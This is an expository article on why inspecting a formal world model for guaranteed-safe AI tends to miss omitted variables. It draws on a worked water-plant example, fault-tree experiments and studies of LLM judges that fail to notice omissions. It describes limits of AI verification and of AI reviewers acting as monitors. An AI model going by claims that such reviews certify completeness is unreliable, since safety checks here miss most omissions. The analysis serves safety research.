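# Omitted variables and missing mechanisms: what inspecting a formal world model does not reveal

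## World models, audits and the two ways a model can be wrong

In AI safety research, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of how actions change the part of the world that matters for safety. Engineers already write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Some AI researchers want to do the same for AI systems in general. People would write the model, or at least inspect it, and a program would check the AI's proposed actions against it. Part of the appeal is that people would need to understand only the model, rather than the AI itself, which is usually a neural network too large for anyone to read.

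A model can state something false, which is an error of commission, or leave out something that matters, which is an error of omission. Inspection suits errors of commission because the false statement is there for the inspector to question. It is much less clear how inspection helps with omissions.

### Where the trust goes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of the proposal, which combines the world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification formally states which outcomes in the model are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether an AI output meets the specification according to the model. It returns a proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation, and only outputs that pass are used in the real world.

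The AI itself can stay a black box, but the safety guarantee then depends on the other parts. The verifier is the least worrying of them, since a few hundred lines of code can check a finished proof. The guarantee depends mostly on the world model, because it holds only "with respect to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and they propose to deal with omissions through deliberately cautious models and monitoring during use. They also reply to critics that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. However, a world model makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

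Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness concerns only the link between a computer program and a model, and that there was no theory of the link between the model and the world. On 5 October 1960, for example, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large force of incoming Soviet missiles because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for this. A proof that the software met its specification would not have revealed the mistake, because the specification would have been based on the same model, which left out the moon. The alarm did not lead to a response because a group of people examined it and found it implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York that day.

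Aviation provides similar evidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step that shows that an implementation meets its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards, and ultimately to how people described the environment and searched it for danger. This is the judgment of two experienced practitioners, not a statistical study, and aviation's verification is unusually slow and expensive. By their count, guaranteed safe AI covers three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering. The five it omits, or at best leaves implicit, include hazard analysis, the organised search for what could go wrong.

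One check on such a system is a model audit, in which people or AI systems inspect the written model without observing what happens when anyone uses it. Another is a decision review, which judges the AI system's individual outputs or actions, including their observed effects. The people who doubted the Thule alarm were doing a rough decision review. Smith gives a more ordinary example, a robot arm that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and learns from its force sensors whether the wheel's position matches the model. Learning this way works only if the sensors are good and the mistakes are small enough to recover from.

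### A controller that doses chlorine

Take an invented water plant. Each day an AI controller decides how much chlorine to add, and enough of it must survive the trip through the pipes to keep the water safe at the tap. The world model has four variables:

- T, the temperature of the water in degrees Celsius
- O, the organic matter in the water, in milligrams per litre
- D, the chlorine dose that the AI orders, in milligrams per litre
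- R, the chlorine that remains at the tap, in milligrams per litre

It has two equations and one assumption in words:

O = 1 + 0.1 × T

R = D − 0.5 × O − 0.3 + e

"The pump delivers the dose that the controller orders."

Warmer water carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, and the pipes use up another 0.3. The term e is day-to-day scatter, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The safety specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per day that R falls below 0.2.

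On a 20-degree day the model gives O = 3. The AI orders a dose of 2.4, so the expected R is 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.6. The danger line is 0.4, or four standard deviations, below that, and the chance of R falling that far is about 1 in 32,000. The verifier approves the dose.

In each row of the table, the model has one defect and is otherwise correct. The verifier's figure stays at 1 in 32,000 throughout.

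| Defect | What is true at the plant | What an inspector can point to | Real daily chance that R is below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Each unit of organic matter uses up 0.55, not 0.5 | The number 0.5 | 1 in 160 |
| False stated assumption | The pump delivers 10% less than the controller orders | The sentence about the pump | 1 in 18 |
| Missing link | Chlorine also decays faster in warm pipes, which costs another 0.2 at 20 degrees | The equation for R, which has no T in it | 1 in 44 |
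| Absent variable | On one day in 50 ammonia washes in from farmland and uses up 0.8 | Nothing that mentions ammonia | 1 in 50 |

### Absent arrows and absent variables

The wrong number and the false sentence are errors of commission, and an engineer who knows the pump has a fair chance of catching the false sentence. The warm pipes and the ammonia are both omissions, but they leave an inspector in very different positions.

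A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows the difference. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, observed that the substantive assumptions in such a diagram are negative ones, conveyed by the missing arrows. An arrow allows for an influence of unknown strength. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, described a missing arrow as a claim of zero influence. Similarly, leaving T out of the equation for R amounts to claiming that temperature makes no difference to R once organic matter and dose are fixed.

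So the inspector can draw the water model and list the links it leaves out. Four variables allow twelve one-way arrows and six two-headed ones, each of which stands for a hidden cause shared by two variables. The model has four arrows: from temperature to organic matter, from temperature to dose (the controller reads the thermometer), and from organic matter and dose to the chlorine at the tap. The other fourteen possible links are absent, and each absence is a claim that somebody can dispute. A water chemist would probably question the claim that temperature has no direct effect on chlorine at the tap.

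Data can help too. Pearl shows that such claims can't be tested one by one but often have testable consequences together. If Z affects X, X affects Y and there are no other links, then Z and Y should be unrelated among cases with the same X. Checking this requires records of the system at work as well as the model itself.

None of this reveals that ammonia is missing from the diagram. The link from ammonia to chlorine doesn't show up as a missing arrow because ammonia isn't one of the diagram's variables. A program could list all fourteen missing links between the variables that are there, but nobody can list the variables that were left out.

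The ammonia arguably leaves a trace in the error term e, which in Pearl's account stands for factors that the modeller left out but judged relevant. Any such factor that influences two or more listed variables has to enter the diagram as an unmeasured node. An inspector can therefore ask whether something unlisted, such as heavy rain, drives both organic matter and chlorine loss, and can dispute the figure of 0.1 for the scatter. A determined inspector might get to the ammonia by asking such questions, but the idea has to come from outside the model, because the symbol e looks the same whether or not there is ammonia in the river. The inspector also can't object to a model just because it omits something. Smith points out that models work by ignoring things. For example, a model for dosing a drug includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music.

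It is hard to measure how often a written model lacks something that matters, because this requires a fuller model for comparison. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tried to measure this for models written by AI, which are one route that guaranteed safe AI might take. They asked five large language models to turn descriptions of situations into formal games with players, states, actions and probabilities. For nine simple games with a known reference version, 134 of 135 attempts passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The usual fault in these games was extra structure, such as bid levels that the description had ruled out.

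In open-ended situations, where people compete for scarce resources or disagree over authority, four of the five language models erred the other way, by leaving things out. Between 77% and 86% of what they wrote had a counterpart in the reference, but they reproduced only 21% to 38% of what the reference contained. These percentages are not error rates, because the researchers derived the reference from criteria they had written themselves, and more than one model of a situation can be reasonable. The researchers also did not test whether the gaps would have changed any decision. The omissions are still a concern, because a planner uses the world model to work out whether an action is reversible. If that model leaves out an affected person, the planner can get the wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct.

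### What the proof is still worth

Ammonia doesn't invalidate any step in the water plant's proof. But with ammonia on 2% of days, the real risk is 0.98 × 0.000032 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.02, which is roughly 630 times the verifier's figure.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote down the general relation. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

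P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. A risk calculation supplies only P(X | A). In their example a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who allows one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe follows if it does, should believe just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure. And a flaw rate of one in a thousand is hardly paranoid: the authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get.

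Suppose the inspector at the water plant has found nothing wrong but allows a 1% chance that the model omits something as bad as the ammonia. The inspector should then estimate the daily risk as 0.99 × 0.000032 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.00023. This exceeds the limit of 0.0001, so the approval no longer holds.

Ord and colleagues split soundness into three factors: the background theories are adequate, the model built on them is adequate, and the calculation is correct. A verifier pushes the probability of a correct calculation towards 1, but it doesn't help when a missing variable makes the model inadequate. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar allowance in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven policy meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand per day, that lower bound is 69% over a year.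 ε is hard to know because it has to include the omissions that nobody has found.

Better error bars are only a partial remedy when a model omits a hazard. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that calibration, which adjusts stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies, cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities that a model represents. This is a little too strong, because if the plant's records include ammonia days, calibration could bring the predicted long-run failure rate close to the observed rate, though it would not show which days are dangerous. If the records come from a dry year with no runoff, they contain no data for making that correction.

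### Two meanings of overconfidence

A missing mechanism, a causal pathway that exists in the world but not in the model, can also make the world safer than the model predicts. Suppose there is no ammonia, and the modellers instead left out a booster station that adds 0.2 of chlorine further down the pipe. R then averages 0.8, the real risk is about one in a billion, and the verifier's figure was far too high. But the model also predicted that R would lie between 0.4 and 0.8 on about 95% of days, and it does so on only half.

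Whether the model without the booster is overconfident depends on what the word means. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes overestimation, which is too high a view of one's own performance or chance of success, from overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. It also covers a third sense, ranking oneself too high against other people, which doesn't apply to world models. Overprecision is visible when ranges that people are 90% sure of contain the right answer less than half the time. A world model's estimate can similarly be too favourable, or its stated uncertainty too small. The model without the booster is overconfident only in the second sense, because its estimate is too unfavourable and its uncertainty is too small.

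Near a safety limit the two faults tend to merge. If an omitted factor adds only scatter, doubling the standard deviation to 0.2, the central prediction of 0.6 remains exactly right. But the danger line is now two standard deviations away instead of four, so the risk is 1 in 44, about 700 times the verifier's figure of 3.2 in 100,000 for the plant. An estimate that low also has little room to be too high, because the true risk can't be below zero but could be almost one. Ord and colleagues use this to answer the objection that an unknown flaw might just as well lower a risk. They accept the objection for middling estimates, but reply that practically any other figure is higher than an extremely low one.

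### The question and the two answers

Are people who have inspected a world model and found nothing wrong systematically overconfident in it? Would they do better to judge the AI's decisions by their effects?

There is a case that inspection can raise confidence faster than it reduces risk, because it removes errors that appear in a specific line of the model but does not supply missing variables. A decision review can reveal a problem without anyone identifying what is missing. For example, someone who tests the tap water every day has a 95% chance of getting a low reading within 150 days, even if they have never thought of ammonia.

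The argument for answering no is that an audit can catch some omissions. An inspector can list missing links, experts can contribute knowledge that the model leaves out, and a cautious modeller can leave a margin for the rest. Decision review would reveal the ammonia only after people had drunk the water, and it comes too late whenever the first failure is catastrophic.

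## The car that will not start: experiments on incomplete fault trees

An inspector who finds nothing wrong in a world model can still suspect that something is missing and allow for it, as the water plant inspector did with the 1% allowance. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether people allow enough for what is missing. Their experiments use fault trees, the diagrams engineers draw to work out how a system could fail.

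### How a fault tree works

A fault tree has a failure at the top, for example "too little chlorine at the tap". Below it are the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, down to basic events whose probabilities somebody can estimate. Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough to cause the one above, while under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate roughly adds them when they are small.

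Suppose the main pump at the water plant breaks down on 1% of days and the backup pump on 5%, and the chlorine tank runs dry on 0.1%. The water is short of chlorine if both pumps break down or the tank is dry. The tree gives 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.0015, or about one day in 670. But if a power cut stops both pumps on another 0.2% of days, the real figure is about 0.0035, more than twice as high. The total can be wrong even when every number in the tree is right, because leaving out a cause has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

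*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists this kind of oversight, which engineers call a common-mode failure, among the ways experts become overconfident. Engineers had already used large fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, so it mattered whether readers of such trees would notice an omission.

### Taking branches off the tree

The same three psychologists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, had already tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with a tree for a more familiar event, "a car fails to start". The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

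Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Nobody told these two groups that a longer version existed. All the students were asked to think of 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and to divide them among the branches. The instructions warned that the tree had a branch for other problems because the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

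Removing a branch from a fault tree doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason, so that branch's share of failures should move to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree omitted the first three branches should therefore have assigned the total, 46.8%, to other problems, but they assigned 14.0%.

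The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became | What it would be if people forgot the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
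| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

The last column shows the share "other" would get from someone who had completely forgotten the missing branches. Because the answers had to add up to 100, that person would scale up all the remaining branches in the same proportions. In the first row, the remaining branches account for 61.1% of failures on the full tree, so "other" would rise from 7.8% to 7.8 / 0.611 = 12.8%. The battery's share would rise from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly what the students gave it.

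Measured from that starting point, the first group of students made about 4% of the correction they needed, the second group 14%, and the mechanics 34%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a bit harsh, although the comparison is rough with groups of 13 and 16, and 34% is still a poor result for professionals. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to the ignition, and those whose tree had no ignition branch put "other" 22.6 percentage points too low.

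A second study replicated the findings and also found that removing branches from the tree lowered people's estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. This result matters more for safety because a safety specification usually sets a limit on the total failure rate.

### More detail, more branches

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much detail the tree gave about each branch. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. People could estimate from a branch's name alone how troublesome it would look when fully described. This suggests that detail in a model gives an inspector little protection if a heading is missing, and that a sparse model with all the right headings may do nearly as well as a detailed one.

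Splitting a branch had a larger effect. The same ignition faults could appear as one branch or as two, an "ignition system" and a "distribution system". People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it was shown as two branches instead of one, so a set assigned 10 failures in 100 as a single branch would be assigned about 13 after the split. Whoever draws the tree can therefore make a hazard look larger or smaller without writing anything false.

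### Why naming the parts matters

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general theory that covers these results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

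P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

In support theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis can be less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its separate parts, whereas probability theory requires the two to be equal. Naming the parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises the hypothesis's judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

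We can estimate the size of the effect by treating the students' percentages on the full tree as units of support. Battery, fuel and engine have a total of 53.3, and everything else has 46.8. On the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, "other" got 14% and the three named branches got 86%. If those three branches still have a support of 53.3, "other" has about 53.3 × 14 / 86 = 8.7. The same set of failures therefore had a support of 46.8 when starting, ignition and mischief were named, but only 8.7 when "other" had to cover them. That is hardly more than the 7.8 "other" had on the full tree, where it didn't have to cover them.

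The 30% gain from splitting a branch fits the theory too. The small effect of added detail fits less well, because a list of the specific faults under a branch also names its parts. Perhaps the effect depends on people having to give each part its own number, which they did for branches but not for the items listed under them.

Support theory also raises a problem for the experiments. The "should" column in the table comes from other people's estimates for the full tree, not from repair records. If naming a cause inflates its share, the full tree's 46.8% may itself be too high. Students and mechanics also disagreed about the full tree, with students giving the battery 26% and mechanics giving it 41%. The experiments show that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes are written down, but they do not show that estimates from the shorter tree are further from the truth.

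The effect can also cause too much alarm. Slovic and colleagues give the example of an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in salt by listing all the improbable ways it could escape. The audience may become more worried because they hadn't realised there were so many. A model that lists every remote hazard could likewise make a system look too dangerous. This does little to protect against a hazard missing from the model, because an inspector can only exaggerate the hazards that are listed.

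### Forgetting, filing and trusting the author

The low figures for "other" could have a more innocent explanation than forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues mention research on people living on flood plains, who tend to treat recent floods as the upper limit on what a flood can do. With a fault tree, the explanation would be that "all other problems" doesn't bring a faulty ignition to mind the way the word "ignition" does.

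Ambiguity means it isn't clear which branch a cause belongs to. A loose battery cable, for instance, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. If the starting branch is missing, people may still remember the cable and file it under "battery".

The credibility explanation is that readers trust whoever drew the tree. They may assume that a competent author would list the most important causes, so anything left out must be minor. If so, a low figure for "other" would be a fairly sensible inference from the evidence they had.

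To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. They isolated availability by having people generate causes of the failure, and measured ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Ambiguity made the problem worse wherever causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

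Some causes could fit under more than one branch, so the percentages in the car table probably overstate how much people forgot. But a cause filed under another branch still counts toward the total, so this ambiguity can't explain why people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures were rarer overall.

The result on credibility is reassuring in one way, since it suggests that people weren't just deferring to the author. But it may not carry over to a model audit. Most adults have their own experience with cars. An inspector who knows less about a field than the leading specialists who wrote the world model has more reason to assume that they included everything important.

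### Listing more causes

If missing causes don't come to mind, asking people to think of some might help. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the same underestimate among managers in the hospitality industry, but it shrank when people first added their own causes to the tree.

However, the remedy can backfire. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, ran four experiments on shortened fault trees. In the first, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less but, like the mechanics, even they didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

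In the second experiment, some people had to list more reasons for the failure than others did. Those who listed more gave "all other problems" a smaller share, even though a longer list puts more of those problems in view. They found the longer list harder to produce, and Ofir concluded that they took the difficulty as a sign that other problems weren't common.

In the last two experiments, people with little knowledge of the subject went by how easy the recall felt, while people with more knowledge went by what they had recalled. So asking for a long list should help a water chemist, who can fill it and will be guided by what is on it. A generalist who struggles to reach the fifth item may end up more confident in the model than before. This extrapolates from fault trees to audits, but it suggests that an audit team should get its lists from people who know the domain, and shouldn't treat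 a reviewer's failure to think of anything else as evidence that the model is complete.

### From estimating to auditing

The participants were using the tree to help them divide up failures, not auditing it as a model, so the size of "other" is only an indirect measure of whether they noticed a gap. If someone had shown the mechanics the shortened tree and asked what was missing, most would very likely have mentioned the ignition.

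Safety engineers argued over this point on a mailing list in 2014. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, had cited the fault-tree experiments as a reason to worry about safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Patrick Graydon objected that no one in the experiments had the job of checking the tree sceptically, as a regulator or independent assessor would. Graydon thought the evidence too weak to be useful and supported a call for systematic study.

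In reply, Squair pointed to a 2006 review by Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, who searched three published safety cases for faulty reasoning and found omitted evidence in all three. The case for European airspace didn't consider how different geographical areas might affect each other. Another, for a nuclear waste repository, relied on experts to choose which uncertain scenarios to analyse and gave no evidence about the scenarios they rejected. Squair presumed that regulators had reviewed and approved all three.

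This evidence supports both sides. If the presumption is right, serious omissions got past people whose job was to look for them. But Greenwell and colleagues then found those omissions through a kind of audit, reading the documents and searching for specific types of flaw. Three safety cases are too few to show how often either kind of review succeeds. They do support Squair's suggestion of setting up a red team, because its only task would be to find weaknesses, which the people in the car experiment never had to do.

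The car experiment was easier than an audit in another respect, because it asked about frequencies ("for every 100 times"). Tversky and Koehler found that the gap between people's estimate for a whole and the sum of their estimates for its named parts is larger when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. An inspector who has to state the probability that a model is incomplete may therefore do worse than the students.

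The car tree also had a branch for "all other problems", whereas a world model made of equations usually has nothing like it. The nearest equivalent is the allowance for a flawed argument that Ord and colleagues recommend. Participants in the experiments gave "other" between 30% and 49% of the share it should have had. If the water inspector's 1% allowance for something as bad as the ammonia is too low by a similar factor, it should be 2% or 3%, and the estimated daily risk rises from 0.00023 to between 0.0004 and 0.0006. That error is much smaller than the 630-fold error of an inspector who makes no allowance, so including an allowance matters more than getting its size right.

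The biggest difference is that the students and mechanics had all heard of the missing ignition faults, and a single word would have reminded them. A reminder would not have helped with many of the omissions that cause accidents. Slovic and colleagues describe the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. They also describe how dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, until average yearly losses were higher than before. An inspector could have found either mechanism only by working it out or seeing it happen, and experiments with shortened trees don't test whether people can do that.

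## AI reviewers of AI-written notes, answer keys and tests

An AI reviewer would have some advantages over the students and mechanics who filled in fault trees. It has read about more ways for a car or a water plant to fail than any one person has, and it can go through a long model hundreds of times at little cost. AI systems may also write the world models, because people would take a very long time to write one for anything much bigger than a water plant. If one AI system writes the model and another audits it, safety depends partly on whether the auditor notices what the writer left out. Most of the evidence on this comes from poems, medical notes, answer keys and software tests, which are simpler than world models.

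### Missing lines in poems and code

In June 2025, language models were bad at noticing that something was missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 of them a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were gone. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. The score, called F1, is 100 if a model lists every missing line and nothing else, and falls if it overlooks lines or wrongly lists them. A simple program that compares the two documents would score 100. The best average among the models was 71.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

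The researchers also ran the reverse test on three of the models, adding lines instead of removing them.

| Model | Poems, lines added | Poems, lines removed | Code, lines added | Code, lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

The average difference is 56.9 points, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the added lines came from Harry Potter. A reader can spot a sentence about Hogwarts in a poem or a piece of code without looking at the original, but usually needs the original to notice that a line is missing.

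Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a marker where each deletion had been made, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. That fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help almost any reader.

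Parts of this benchmark are now largely solved. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations, includes a rerun labelled Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. It scored 98.6 on the poems and 100 on the number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on the code changes, depending on the version of the rerun. Models released in 2026 may well do better. However, Fu and colleagues warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general, because their test supplies the complete original.

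### One missing fact in a medical note

Medical notes are a harder test because the reviewer has to compare meanings, not just lines. Some doctors use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. The usual automated check is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

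*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice omissions. Fox's company, Composo, uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but that judge did badly.

The researchers needed notes with exactly one known gap. They couldn't simply treat notes by clinicians as complete, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in ways that mattered, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note. So they worked from the transcripts instead:

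1. An AI model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing the note, and three AI critics checked the list.
2. The researchers repaired the note until it matched the list. This was the clean version.
3. They made a flawed version by changing one thing. In 298 pairs they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.
4. For the removals, a panel of AI models checked that the edit had worked and that the note still read naturally.

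Removing a fact was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the panel's check.

Eight judge designs then scored the notes. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. The designs also varied in whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and in whether it answered once or eight times. The researchers measured discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its unflawed version, with ties counting half. Random guessing would get 0.5. The designs got between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

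Four of the eight designs only had to check whether the transcript supported the note, so it isn't very surprising that they missed omissions. The other four were told to look for missing information but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. A judge from a different model family, Google's Gemini, showed the same gap.

In real use, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note, with no clean version of the same note for comparison. The design with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes/no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the clean ones.

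Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy: widening what the judge checks, changing the answer format, asking eight times, rewording the instructions, and letting an automatic optimiser rewrite them. These mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes, whether or not anything was missing. Composo's judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors, but deleting it lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6% without adding false alarms, though it was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes. The optimiser's gains disappeared on unseen notes.

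The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first. With a large reasoning budget, one plain judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions. It seems to have improved at least as much on additions and alterations, so the gap didn't close.

### Asking about one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues think the problem with asking a judge "is anything missing?" is that it gives the judge nothing to check. They replace it with many small questions, such as "does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?", each of which a judge can answer by looking for something specific.

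They tested two versions. In the first, which they call the pipeline, one AI call lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another call drops weak items and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The pipeline then checks each fact against the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second version uses a single prompt, written by the optimiser, to have one model list the facts and check them itself. This version worked only once the model was allowed to reason.

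| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score. Both clearly outperform the ordinary judges but still miss most omissions.

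The list accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79, which resembles the effect of splitting a branch in the fault-tree experiments.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts and checking them, which favors a method that does the same. A cruder recipe with different prompts reached similar discrimination, which partly answers this objection. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the results. Finally, the rates changed a lot on 261 notes from commercial scribes, where the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of the rest, and the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some flags on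 notes without a known omission may have been correct, because real notes leave out more than the artificial ones did.

Both versions usually miss the error when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The pipeline is also worse than the ordinary judges at spotting additions, because an invented examination finding doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the note. Anyone using the pipeline would also need an ordinary judge.

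These rates make it possible to estimate how much a clean report from an AI reviewer should reassure anyone. The inspector at the water plant allowed a 1% chance that the model omits something as bad as the ammonia. Suppose an AI reviewer does as well on world models as the single prompt did on critical omissions, and reports nothing. A clean report has a probability of 0.411 if the omission is there and 0.938 if it isn't, so the inspector's 1% should fall to

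0.01 × 0.411 / (0.01 × 0.411 + 0.99 × 0.938) = 0.0044

or 0.44%. The estimated daily risk falls from 0.00023 to 0.00012, which is still above the limit of 0.0001. With the best of the eight ordinary judges, the 1% would fall only to 0.98%. An inspector who takes that judge's silence as a good sign is making a mistake.

### Why questions can't certify a list

The small questions in Fox's remedy come from a transcript. A reviewer without one has to think them up, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple argument that thinking them up can never establish completeness. The paper examines the answer keys and software tests that AI systems now write to define what counts as correct for other AI systems.

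Let V be the set of all candidates for a list, S the set of those that belong on it, and K the list somebody has written. Suppose the reviewer has an adviser who always correctly answers "does x belong to S?" for any x the reviewer names.

1. Anything wrongly included is in K. The reviewer can find all such errors by asking about each item in K.
2. Anything wrongly omitted is outside K, so the reviewer has to name it before asking about it.
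3. Suppose the reviewer asks about some of the candidates outside K, but not all of them, and the answer is always no. Let w be a candidate that the reviewer didn't ask about.
4. The reviewer would have heard exactly the same answers whether or not w belongs to S. The answers therefore can't show that K is complete.

At the water plant, K contains temperature, organic matter and dose, the three quantities the model uses to predict chlorine at the tap. An inspector who could get a true answer to "does ammonia use up chlorine?" would still have to think to ask about ammonia. The argument applies equally to people and AI systems, and better judgment wouldn't help, because the adviser's judgment is already perfect.

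Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't show that omissions are impossible to notice. A reviewer might name ammonia on the first attempt. Knowing the size of S would also help. A reviewer who knew that exactly four things affect the chlorine would see that a list of three was incomplete, but would still have to find the fourth.

Random sampling can also put a limit on how much is missing. If a reviewer draws 300 candidates at random from outside K and none of them belongs in K, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the outside candidates do. This would be useful for a dictionary but much less so for a world model, because nobody can draw at random from everything that might affect a water supply, and a single missing item can cause an accident.

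### How well AI reviewers find the gaps

The argument does not show how often a reviewer will think of the right candidate. Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 answer keys, each listing the words that fit a dictionary definition. The reviewing model saw each key in one of three forms: correct, with two wrong words added, or with two right words removed. It could propose words to remove and to add.

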